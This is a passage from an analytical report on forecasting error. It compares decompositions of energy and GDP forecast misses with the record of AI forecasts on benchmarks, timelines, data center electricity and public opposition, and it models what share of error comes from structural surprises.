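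The 75 percent figure measures how well bad assumptions explain why some forecasts were much worse than others, while the 45 percent figure measures how much of the average error would disappear without them. The 75 percent figure comes from the simplest version of the regression, which includes only the three assumptions. The 45 percent figure comes from a version that adds terms for each year and each institution, and the year terms absorb whatever made a year hard to forecast for everyone. Adding these terms cuts the estimated effect of trade errors by more than half, from 0.083 to 0.031.

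The estimated effect of trade errors depends heavily on 2009, when German GDP fell by 5.6 percent and world trade by nearly 13 percent. Forecasters who did not foresee the financial crisis were wrong about both. Without the 2009 forecasts, only about 6 percent of the sample, the estimate falls from 0.03 to 0.01.

Engelke and colleagues also warn that their result shows causation only if forecasters set their assumptions before deriving GDP from them. A forecaster who is too optimistic about German GDP might raise the trade assumption to match. They cite studies of the European Commission's forecasts that gave similar figures. One found that wrong assumptions and the economy outside the European Union could account for up to about 60 percent of the error one year ahead.

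Heinisch, Scaramella and Schult (2025), in *Assumption Errors and Forecast Accuracy*, tried to address the problem of causation. For each institution, they calculated the average error the others made in the same assumption for the same year. One institution's optimism about Germany cannot affect the others' trade assumptions, so they used this average to isolate the part of each trade error that did not come from the institution's own view of Germany. In a simple version of the analysis, the estimated effect of trade errors was 0.105, compared with 0.083 in the 2019 study. With the new estimate, an assumption that is wrong by 5 percentage points of trade growth adds about 2.6 to the squared GDP error, compared with 2.1 using the 2019 estimate.

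They conclude that ordinary regression understates the importance of trade assumptions. The result for oil prices was ambiguous, and in some versions larger oil price errors went with smaller GDP errors. They did not recalculate the 1.13, but if trade has a stronger effect, correct assumptions would remove more than 45 percent of the squared error.

The new method does not solve the problem of 2009, though. The crisis made every institution's trade assumption wrong at once, so the average of the other institutions' errors also reflects the crisis's other effects on the German economy.

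### Core assumptions and method

In his 1978 book *Forecasting*, Ascher compared old forecasts from several fields and concluded that their accuracy depended mainly on their core assumptions and much less on the method. An elaborate model built on wrong assumptions only works out their consequences in more detail.

A few years later, according to Craig and colleagues, a visiting scholar named Will Keepin used a hand calculator and some of the main input assumptions from a study of the world's energy future to reproduce its results almost exactly. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute in Austria, had spent several years and millions of dollars on the study.

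Armstrong's *Forecasting with Econometric Methods* (1978) surveyed 21 experts on statistical models of the economy. Ninety-five percent agreed that such models gave more accurate short-term forecasts than other methods, and 72 percent agreed that more complex models were more accurate. Armstrong found little support for either belief in 41 published studies. After EIA switched to a more detailed model for its 1994 edition, O'Neill and Desai saw no clear improvement in its forecasts three, five or seven years ahead.

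A core assumption can be an input or a belief about structure, so Ascher's result does not mean that inputs matter more than structure. Dupree and West's 1972 forecast assumed that energy use would keep growing at about its old rate, which is a belief about how the system works. Hudson and Jorgenson's assumption of $25 oil was an input, and it was correct. Ascher was optimistic about short-term forecasting, but he expected long-term forecasts to stay inaccurate even with better assumptions, because society changes quickly and in unanticipated ways.

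Ascher used the term "assumption drag" for forecasters' habit of keeping an assumption after evidence contradicts it. Demographers also use the term, for example to describe population forecasters who were slow to accept that birth rates were falling. Oil forecasters showed the same habit after prices jumped in 1979 and 1980. Most analysts expected prices to keep rising steadily, and they continued to forecast high prices as the market changed. By 1986 the price was less than half its 1981 level.

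Drag, the continued use of outdated assumptions, makes a structural surprise look bigger in the records than it was. If people change their behavior in 1980, forecasts made before then are wrong because nobody could have known. If forecasters keep the old assumption until 1985, five more years of forecasts are wrong, even though evidence of the change was available. An audit counts all of these errors together, but only the errors in forecasts made before 1980 are structural surprises, and the later ones are parameter errors.

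### What the studies leave unexplained

Each study that splits an error ends up with a remainder that it cannot attribute to the inputs it checked.

| Study | Forecast | Horizon | Unexplained remainder | What counts as unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craig and colleagues, on Hudson and Jorgenson | US energy use in 2000 | 21 years | Forecast 63% too high | The whole miss, with energy prices about right and GDP not checked |
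| O'Neill and Desai | US energy use | 10 years or more | Energy intensity over 15% too low | What is left after removing errors in GDP and in the starting figures |
| Huntington | Oil prices | 5 to 10 years | Most of the error, no figure | Errors from the way demand responds to price in the models |
| Engelke and colleagues | German GDP growth | Up to 2 years | 55% of squared error | What is left if assumptions about oil, trade and the exchange rate are correct |
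| European Commission study | EU GDP growth | 1 year | At least 40% of the error | What assumptions and the economy outside the EU do not account for |
| National Academies, Palm City bridge | Traffic | Opening of the bridge | Traffic 60% below forecast | A miss that the researchers could not trace to any cause |

These figures can't be averaged because they measure different things. The German remainder is a share of squared error, while the energy intensity figure is an error in one factor. The intensity error can't be converted to a share of the total error either, because at 15 percent it is several times larger than the 4 percent error in energy use that it helped produce.

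The unexplained share of forecast error is large at every horizon, but only part of it comes from structural surprises. Some comes from errors in assumptions the researchers did not check. Engelke and colleagues left interest rates out of their main analysis because too few institutions published their assumptions. When they added interest rates, the sample shrank to 340 forecasts, and errors in the interest rate were strongly correlated with errors in GDP. Checking more assumptions would therefore probably leave less than 55 percent of the error unexplained. Similarly, checking Hudson and Jorgenson's GDP figure might reduce their unexplained share of 63 percent.

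Ordinary year-to-year variation also adds to forecast error. O'Neill and Desai estimate that energy use in a single year typically differs from its trend by about 1 percent, because of things like the weather. Long-range models aren't designed to predict this variation, so even a perfect one would typically miss by about that much. This is a small part of the error in a ten-year forecast, but it can be half the error in a two-year forecast.

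Another part of forecast error is persistent bias, which forecasters could have corrected. *Understanding Errors in EIA Projections of Energy Demand* examined 14 combinations of fuel and sector over five-year horizons and found errors of up to 7 percent a year, mostly in a consistent direction. Residential electricity was among the forecasts with a significant bias. Errors that repeat in the same direction for years are more like assumption drag than surprise.

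Some of the bias may be deliberate. The economist Auffhammer tested whether EIA's errors fit a forecaster who considers a miss in one direction worse than an equal miss in the other, and found strong evidence of this for GDP, energy intensity and several fuel prices. An agency that fears shortages more than surpluses, for example, would sensibly lean toward high forecasts, and the resulting errors would look like a flaw in the model. The test cannot prove that the bias is deliberate, because honest mistakes in one direction would produce similar errors.

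The remainder also leaves out some structural surprises, because they are counted as input errors. For a German forecaster, the collapse of world trade in 2009 was a wrong input, but it came from a financial crisis that models of world trade could not represent. Changes in law cause the same problem. According to O'Neill and Desai's summary, a 1995 study by Cohen and colleagues found that most large errors in EIA's early forecasts came from combining high price assumptions with the assumption that existing regulations would stay in place, when the government often repealed or drastically changed them. If a model has a setting for price controls, rerunning it with the controls off can remove the error. Without that setting, the error from the same repeal ends up in the remainder.

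## How AI forecasts have fared and what they left out

Few numerical AI forecasts are more than five years old, so nobody can yet check one over a period close to the 28 years that Dupree and West forecast. Most of the AI forecasts that had come due by December 2026 concern test scores, which are easy to check. Forecasts of data center electricity use are only beginning to come due, and forecasters have seldom made numerical forecasts of how voters, employees and investors would react to AI.

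### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and related trends. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, answers were known for 38 of the 172 questions, including four about how well AI would do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI achieved.

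| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems for school students) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (gold-medal score in July 2025) | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones, because faster progress in language models raises all four scores at once, just as a recession makes both EIA's coal and electricity projections too high. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, but these would be the chances of all four results only if the results were independent.

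The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Predicting faster progress in every technology would have made the AI forecasts more accurate and the climate forecasts less accurate.

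The AI forecasts seem to have missed mostly because of parameter errors. Over the 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, although part of the rule's success came from questions about slow-moving quantities. The Olympiad result is the strongest candidate for a structural surprise. The systems that won gold had learned by trial and error to reason at length before answering, and companies first sold models trained mainly in this way in late 2024, so a forecaster in 2022 had no record of them. But researchers had been finding new methods for a decade, and a trend line through past scores already includes the effect of those methods, so a forecaster only had to assume that researchers would keep finding new ones.

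### Mathematics outruns the experts

In June 2025 the institute began surveying 339 experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One question was about FrontierMath, a test of original problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. The median expert expected AI to score 75 percent on the test's first three tiers by 2030, and only 23 percent of the experts expected 90 percent or more (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

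On the fourth and hardest tier, the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a new model scored 97.6 percent in September 2026, which works out to 40 of 41 problems. The new model has therefore almost certainly passed 75 percent on the easier tiers, more than three years before the experts' date.

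The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI, the research organization that maintains it, corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If no model could have earned a point on any of those 19 problems, out of about 50, the 5 percent would become about 8 percent on the sound problems. The 38 percent that GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, scored on the old version would become about 61 percent. The corrections therefore account for only a small part of the rise. OpenAI also funded the test and can see 28 of the 48 problems in the old Tier 4, but according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the model scored 55 percent on the problems OpenAI could not see and 25 percent on those it could.

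A score that stops at 100 percent cannot keep growing by a constant percentage, so it helps to convert it to odds, the ratio of problems solved to problems missed:

odds = score ÷ (100% − score)

Scores of 5 and 97.6 percent correspond to odds of about 0.05 and 40. The odds rose about 760-fold in 14 months, doubling roughly every month and a half. At that rate, a score takes about nine months to go from 10 to 90 percent. Someone who expected gains of ten points a year would have predicted that the same climb would take eight years.

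This was a parameter error. OpenAI credits the new model to advances in pre-training (learning from a vast body of text) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The panelists knew both methods in 2025, and nearly a quarter of them forecast near-perfect scores from the same records.

The panel also considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one by then. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20 percent chance by 2030 and a 60 percent chance by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, discovered with the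 company's model Claude, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

The panel's run of misses in the same direction discredits it. A single miss would not, because events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. Several doubters thought that such problems needed entirely new kinds of AI. Others pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which they thought almost ruled out 2027 and 2030. Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and independent mathematicians reported the next day that several checkers had accepted it. Panelists with high forecasts had mentioned Lean, so verification of this kind was also foreseeable.

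A forecast can depend as much on how the question is worded as on the technology. In January 2025, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that AI would solve a Millennium problem in December 2033. But Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI working independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge worked with Claude, and journals are slow to publish, so a question like this can stay open long after the mathematics is done.

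AI can score nearly perfectly on one test and still fail to solve most open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems 68 unsolved problems from a list that began with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3 percent), and the other four solved none. Companies announce only their successes, so a forecaster who relied on announcements would overestimate the success rate, for the same reason that case histories exaggerate how often plans fail.

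### Time horizons and dates for general AI

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, in hours a human expert would need. In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the LEAP experts forecast that the longest horizon at 80 percent success would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

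The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but their median date for eight hours was 2030, so they evidently expected the trend to slow soon. The superforecasters said 2028, although they had been the more cautious group in the 2022 tournament.

Nobody can score forecasts of general AI yet. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Müller and Bostrom's 2016 survey of researchers found roughly a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by mid-century, and later surveys gave earlier dates. The LEAP experts' median in spring 2026 was still 2050, provided it happens this century. Their definition was demanding, though, requiring AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost.

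### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small research group called the AI Futures Project, missed in the opposite direction. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over programming and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began.

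AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At a pace of 75 percent, for example, a milestone that the scenario puts 24 months away would take 32. The 65 percent figure is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75 percent, because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at an annual rate of about $20 billion instead of the predicted $18 billion.

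By mid-2026 the authors had raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Their forecast dates changed more. The dates moved later during 2025, and then Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder milestone moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in a single quarter, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

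*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a simple way to estimate when that will be. Call the factor by which AI speeds up programmers the uplift, and assume that the gain, uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals until the uplift is 20:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂(19 ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, which put the date 21 months away, in spring 2028. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. An uplift of 1.2 would push the date back to spring 2029. Uncertainty about the current uplift can therefore move the forecast by a year and a half.

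The scenario's misses for 2025 were again parameter errors, since it predicted the right developments in roughly the right order but at the wrong speed. Its boldest structural claim is that using AI to automate AI research will sharply accelerate progress. That claim mostly concerns events after the Automated Coder, so the 2025 grades provide little evidence for or against it.

### Electricity for data centers

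Analysts project data center electricity in two main ways. One starts from equipment:

electricity = number of servers × average power per server × hours × overhead for cooling

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used this approach in a 2024 report for the US Department of Energy. Its researchers estimated that data centers used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. Although the forecast looked only four years ahead, the upper figure is nearly twice the lower one, mainly because nobody knew how many AI chips companies would buy or how heavily they would use them.

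A utility cannot tell from chip sales how many servers will end up in its own territory, so it counts the companies that ask for a connection:

expected load = power requested × chance that the customer builds there × share of the request it uses

Suppose a company wants one 500-megawatt site and applies to five utilities to see which can connect it soonest. Its applications total 2,500 megawatts. If each utility has a one-in-five chance of getting the site and the company will use 70 percent of the power it requests, each should plan for 500 × 0.2 × 0.7, or 70 megawatts, for a total of 350. But each utility sees only its own application. If each assumes a 50 percent chance of getting the site, together they will plan for 875 megawatts, two and a half times as much as they should. Several utilities in the Northwest made the same mistake in the 1970s when they counted the same factory.

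Utilities' combined forecast of five-year growth in national peak demand rose from 23 gigawatts in 2022 to 128 in 2024 and 166 in 2025, according to the consulting firm Grid Strategies. The last figure is roughly a fifth of the country's present peak. The firm thought utilities had probably overstated the growth due to data centers, which was larger than market analysts expected. The LEAP experts, who were asked only about AI, expected it to use 4 percent of American electricity in 2027 and 7 percent in 2030, up from about 1 percent.

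Some analysts see a repeat of WPPSS in the Northwest. In *The Northwest Hasn't Learned the Lessons of WPPSS ("Whoops")*, Feinstein (2026) criticizes a regional study that utilities paid for and now cite in support of new gas plants. The study, by the consulting firm E3, found that the region would be short of 8.7 gigawatts by 2030. Counting projects already under way cuts this to 5.6 gigawatts. E3 also used a single growth rate, about 2.5 percent a year, where most regional studies used several, from −0.5 to 3.2 percent. Feinstein works for the Sightline Institute, a think tank that opposes new gas plants, but the criticism of the single growth rate is fair.

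The comparison is weaker on the size of the possible error. Over five years, growth of 2.5 percent a year raises demand by 13 percent, while the lowest rate reduces it by 2.5 percent. If the lowest rate proves right, E3's demand figure will be 16 percent too high, whereas the 1974 forecast for 1981–82 was 27 percent too high. The planners of the 1970s also extended a long trend that was about to end, while today's planners are forecasting a break from the trend, since Washington's electricity use fell by 2 percent between 2014 and 2024. The lesson from WPPSS that trends break could therefore support either side. AI is also not the weak point in E3's number, since Feinstein reports that the firm used a low figure for data centers and a high one for electric cars and heating.

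The better parallel is that E3, like the forecasters of the 1970s, treated demand as something customers would not adjust. It did not consider that data centers might cut their use for a few hours when the grid is under strain. Another firm, Sylvan Energy Analytics, did, and the shortfall disappeared in two of its five scenarios and stayed below 1.2 gigawatts in two more.

### Voters, employees and investors

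On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centers in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of data centers won almost all of them. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents complained of higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. The votes resemble the freeway revolts, except that data centers are easier to relocate than ring roads, and a developer that has applied in several places may lose one and build in another.

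The forecasts had only partly allowed for such opposition. Some LEAP panelists with low electricity forecasts had mentioned permits, water, transmission lines and the political effort that construction would take, which lowered their numbers a little. But none of the forecasts discussed here gave a probability that voters would reject projects in dozens of towns at once, and the equipment formula has no term for voter opposition.

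Forecasters did make numerical predictions about public opinion, but they overshot. *AI 2027* made its biggest predictive error, by its writers' own assessment, on public salience, or how prominent AI is among people's concerns. The survey chosen to measure it showed no increase. In a separate contest for 2025, salience also rose more slowly than the average forecaster expected, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Yet 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), from the polling center AP-NORC. People can want something to slow down without ranking it among the country's main problems, so a forecast of salience does not cover whether people want AI to slow down.

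People inside the industry also called for a slowdown. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed laws that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can be used to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

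*AI 2027* has two endings, and in one of them the leading company slows down after the public learns of a dangerous model. The authors' numerical forecasts do not include such a slowdown. In mid-2026 they acknowledged that their documents had implied an adjustment for government intervention and similar delays, although some of them had assumed there would be none. They now forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is a conditional projection, like EIA's, so a reader who takes Kokotajlo's mid-2028 as a prediction of the actual date is assuming that governments and companies will not slow down.

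Share prices also fell that autumn. On November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Several LEAP panelists had cited the risk of an AI bubble to explain their low electricity forecasts. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the stock market rises 30 percent in 2026. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors were worried about financing and returns, and about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. Political and financial risks can thus reinforce each other, and forecasters who treat them as small, separate risks will miss this.

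### Friction or trend

Arvind Narayanan, who also co-wrote the LEAP paper, and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that social and institutional friction will determine how fast AI changes the economy. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and the spread of those products through the economy. Inventions can come quickly, but products spread only as fast as people, companies and laws adapt. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little for decades, until owners rearranged the buildings and the work around the new motors. On this view, a leap in test scores is a poor guide to the economy in the next few years.

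In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. Self-driving taxis, for example, need approval city by city. The best evidence that adoption lags behind capability is radiology, where software became good at reading many scans and hospitals kept hiring radiologists.

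The opposite reading is that growing AI capability has repeatedly overcome such obstacles. Nothing in the tournament or the LEAP surveys suggests that institutions slowed the growth of test scores, and people who counted on institutions to delay progress in mathematics were wrong within about a year. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after the employees' letter. Revenue fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view less well than test scores do, because it reflects the spread of products as well as invention. Forecasters in the 2025 contest underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, and Anthropic's revenue grew roughly tenfold a year for several years.

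Both readings can be right about different customers. Coding tools were among the fastest-selling AI products, and nobody needs a license to write software or a planning permit to install it. Hospitals, taxi companies and data center developers all need outside approval. Forecasts of capability and software revenue have therefore mostly been too low, apart from bold ones like *AI 2027*. Forecasts that depend on permits are the most vulnerable to the votes of November 2026.

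Those votes came too late to affect any data center already running, and a rejected project would not have used electricity for another year or more, so the demand figures for 2026 will look much the same whichever reading is correct. The LEAP forecasts provide an early test. The experts expected AI to use 4 percent of American electricity in 2027 and to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024. If capability keeps beating expectations while electricity use and assisted hours fall short of these forecasts, Narayanan and Kapoor will have the stronger argument.

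## What share of AI forecasting error to expect from structural surprises

No study has measured how much of the error in AI forecasts comes from structural surprises. Researchers would need a large set of AI forecasts with known outcomes and would have to trace each error to its source, as others have done for German growth forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's basic weaknesses. For now, an estimate has to combine arithmetic, forecasting records from older fields and a good deal of judgment.

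### A formula for the share

AI forecasts often miss by a multiple, so it makes sense to measure their errors in logarithms, which treat a forecast of twice the actual value and a forecast of half of it as equally wrong. Suppose each log error is the sum of an ordinary part, which covers parameter errors, input errors and noise, and a part due to structural surprises. If the two parts are independent and each averages zero, their mean squares add up:

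mean squared log error = (ln F)² + p × (ln S)²

Here F is the typical ordinary error expressed as a factor, p is the chance of a surprise before the target date, and S is the factor by which a surprise raises or lowers the outcome. The share due to surprises is

share = p × (ln S)² ÷ [(ln F)² + p × (ln S)²]

If the ordinary error is a factor of 1.5 and a surprise worth a factor of 2 occurs 30 percent of the time, surprises account for about 47 percent of the total squared error in natural logs. The ordinary term is 0.164 and the surprise term is 0.3 × 0.480, or 0.144. If surprises occur only 10 percent of the time, their share falls to about 23 percent.

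| Size of the surprise | 10% chance, ordinary error 1.5 | 30% chance, ordinary error 1.5 | 30% chance, ordinary error 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 9% | 23% | 4% |
| Factor of 2 | 23% | 47% | 11% |
| Factor of 3 | 42% | 69% | 23% |
| Factor of 5 | 61% | 83% | 39% |

The share is an average over many forecasts and does not describe a typical one. If the chance of a structural surprise is 10 percent, nine forecasts in ten have none. In the tenth, a surprise that changes the outcome by a factor of 2 accounts for about three quarters of the expected squared error.

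### How the share changes with the horizon

Ordinary errors grow with the horizon in a fairly regular way. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied 53 technologies whose costs tended to fall exponentially. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. A forecaster has to estimate the average from past years, so the error comes partly from future shocks and partly from a slightly wrong average that applies every year. In the simplest version, with independent shocks,

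mean squared ordinary error = K² × (t + t² ÷ m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, t the horizon in years and m the number of past years in the record. Farmer and Lafond, who also allowed for correlated shocks, found that their formula matched the errors of forecasts they reconstructed from historical data. The t² term matters for AI because the records are short.

The error from surprises also grows with the horizon, at a rate that depends on whether they change the level or the growth rate. A ban that halves the number of building sites changes the level once. A lasting shortage of chips lowers the growth rate, and its effect accumulates every year. The table uses invented values, with K at 0.2, m at 8, and a 10 percent chance of a surprise each year. The surprise either doubles or halves the level, or multiplies or divides the yearly growth factor by 1.38, which makes the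 two types account for the same share of error at three years. After a surprise of the second type, a quantity that had been doubling every year might grow by only 45 percent a year.

| Horizon | Ordinary error | Share if surprises change the level | Share if surprises change the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 52% | 19% |
| 3 years | 1.5 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 years | 2.6 | 35% | 81% |

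A longer horizon therefore raises the share only if surprises have lasting effects on growth. The efficiency standards of the 1970s and the rise in women's employment had such effects, which is a reason to expect the share to grow with the horizon. Surprises in AI will probably be of this kind more often than one-time jumps, though this is a judgment.

### Ranges from the historical record

Reruns and decompositions of old forecasts limit how much of the error structural surprises can account for. In European and German growth forecasts made up to two years ahead, at least 40 to 55 percent of the error remained unexplained. Using the true population figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 1965 projection of women in the 1980 labor force would have reduced the miss by only a tenth, leaving about 80 percent of the squared error.

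Applying these figures to AI takes two judgments. The first is the size of the remainder, set here at 50 percent for a one-year forecast, 60 percent for three years (an interpolation) and 80 percent for ten. The second is how much of the remainder is structural, since it also contains wrong coefficients, unchecked inputs and noise. A plausible structural share of the remainder is a tenth to two fifths at one year, a quarter to two thirds at three years, and two fifths to nine tenths at ten.

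Multiplying the two gives shares of about 5 to 20 percent at one year, 15 to 40 percent at three years and 30 to 70 percent at ten. These may be too low, because some surprises enter a forecast as wrong inputs, as the collapse of world trade in 2009 did.

A revised forecast from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, shows why only part of the remainder should count. *AI Futures Model* (2025) presents a new model that puts the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that far outperforms a company's human programmers, in December 2031 instead of January 2027. Of the five-year difference, about one year came from new parameter estimates, one from assuming slower growth in computing power and staff, and three from changes to the model's structure.

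Structural changes account for 60 percent of the revision, but they should not be counted as surprises because no unexpected event prompted them. They corrected the old model, which ignored diminishing returns to research, contained a bug and left out the computing power that experiments need. The revision is also only the difference between two forecasts, so it cannot show which is closer to the truth.

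The formula can check the three-year range. With an ordinary error of a factor of 1.5 and surprises worth a factor of 2, surprises account for 15 to 40 percent of the error if one occurs in 6 to 23 percent of three-year periods, or roughly 2 to 8 percent of years. American energy markets had two upheavals between 1950 and 2014, one after the 1973 embargo and one from about 2005. That is 3 percent of years, though what counts as an upheaval is again a judgment.

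The next table adjusts the ranges for four kinds of AI forecast. Every figure in it is a judgment.

| Quantity | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 0–10% | 5–25% | No estimate |
| Computing and power | 5–15% | 15–40% | 30–70% |
| Jobs | 5–20% | 15–45% | 40–75% |
| Law | 20–50% | 30–60% | 50–80% |

Benchmark scores get the lowest shares because forecasters' errors have mostly been about the speed of progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, so there is no ten-year estimate for benchmark scores. For computing and power, the one-year share is low because next year's data centers are already under construction, but later ones still need permits and public consent. Forecasts of total employment are usually safe from structural surprises for a year or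 two. Over ten years, employers can reorganize work and governments can change who may do it, as the radiologists' case suggests.

The row for law is the weakest, since none of the historical remainders concerns legislation. The formula also works only for quantities, such as the number of years until a rule takes effect or the number of projects that voters block, and not for yes-or-no questions. Law gets the highest shares because forecasters, like those at EIA, seldom model what legislators will do.

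### Does the record transfer to AI?

Energy, roads and employment change slowly, and ordinary forecasting errors in these fields are small. The average miss in the road audit was 17 percent, and even in the 1990s it was only about 28 percent (McCahill, 2019, *How reliable are traffic forecasts?*). Where the ordinary error is a factor of 1.2, a 10 percent chance of a surprise that throws the forecast off by a factor of 2 would account for 59 percent of the squared error. Ordinary errors are larger in AI, so the same chance of surprise might account for 23 percent or less, although the surprise would add just as much error.

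Ordinary errors in AI forecasts are large even at short horizons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters in 2021 expected the best model to score 12.7 percent on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, and that many thought a score above 20 percent was extremely unlikely. The best model scored about 50 percent. In odds, the forecast was off by a factor of about seven after about a year.

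Forecasts of general AI are no steadier. In a 2022 survey of researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060. A year later it was 2047, which cut the expected wait from 38 years to 24, a factor of 1.6. In the later survey, the median for automating all jobs, which sounds like a similar milestone, was 2116, or 69 years further off. Gaps this large can arise without any change in society.

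Frequent updating also reduces the share of error from structural surprises. The AI Futures Project planned to revise its forecasts every quarter, so a surprise would affect each forecast only until the next revision. This helps readers who can change their plans as quickly, but not a utility that has already started building a power plant based on an earlier forecast.

The best argument for a larger share is that AI and the conditions around it change quickly. In *broad timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that nine years earlier there were no large language models, nor the transformer neural networks they run on. Ord expects that by 2035 there could be different leading companies, a Chinese chip industry that export controls helped to build, and much stronger public feeling about AI. If three years of AI development bring as much structural change as ten years did in energy,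 structural surprises should account for 30 to 70 percent of the error in a three-year AI forecast.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that organized political opposition could also slow the spread of AI, however capable the technology is. The November 2026 votes against data centers were an early example.

These arguments point in opposite directions, and the record doesn't show how much weight each deserves. A reasonable judgment is that they roughly offset each other for forecasts of up to three years, and that rapid change matters more after that because the effects of lasting changes in growth accumulate. The central estimates of the share of error from structural surprises are therefore about 10 percent at one year, 25 percent at three years, and 50 percent or slightly more at ten years.

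### Forecasts that alter what they predict

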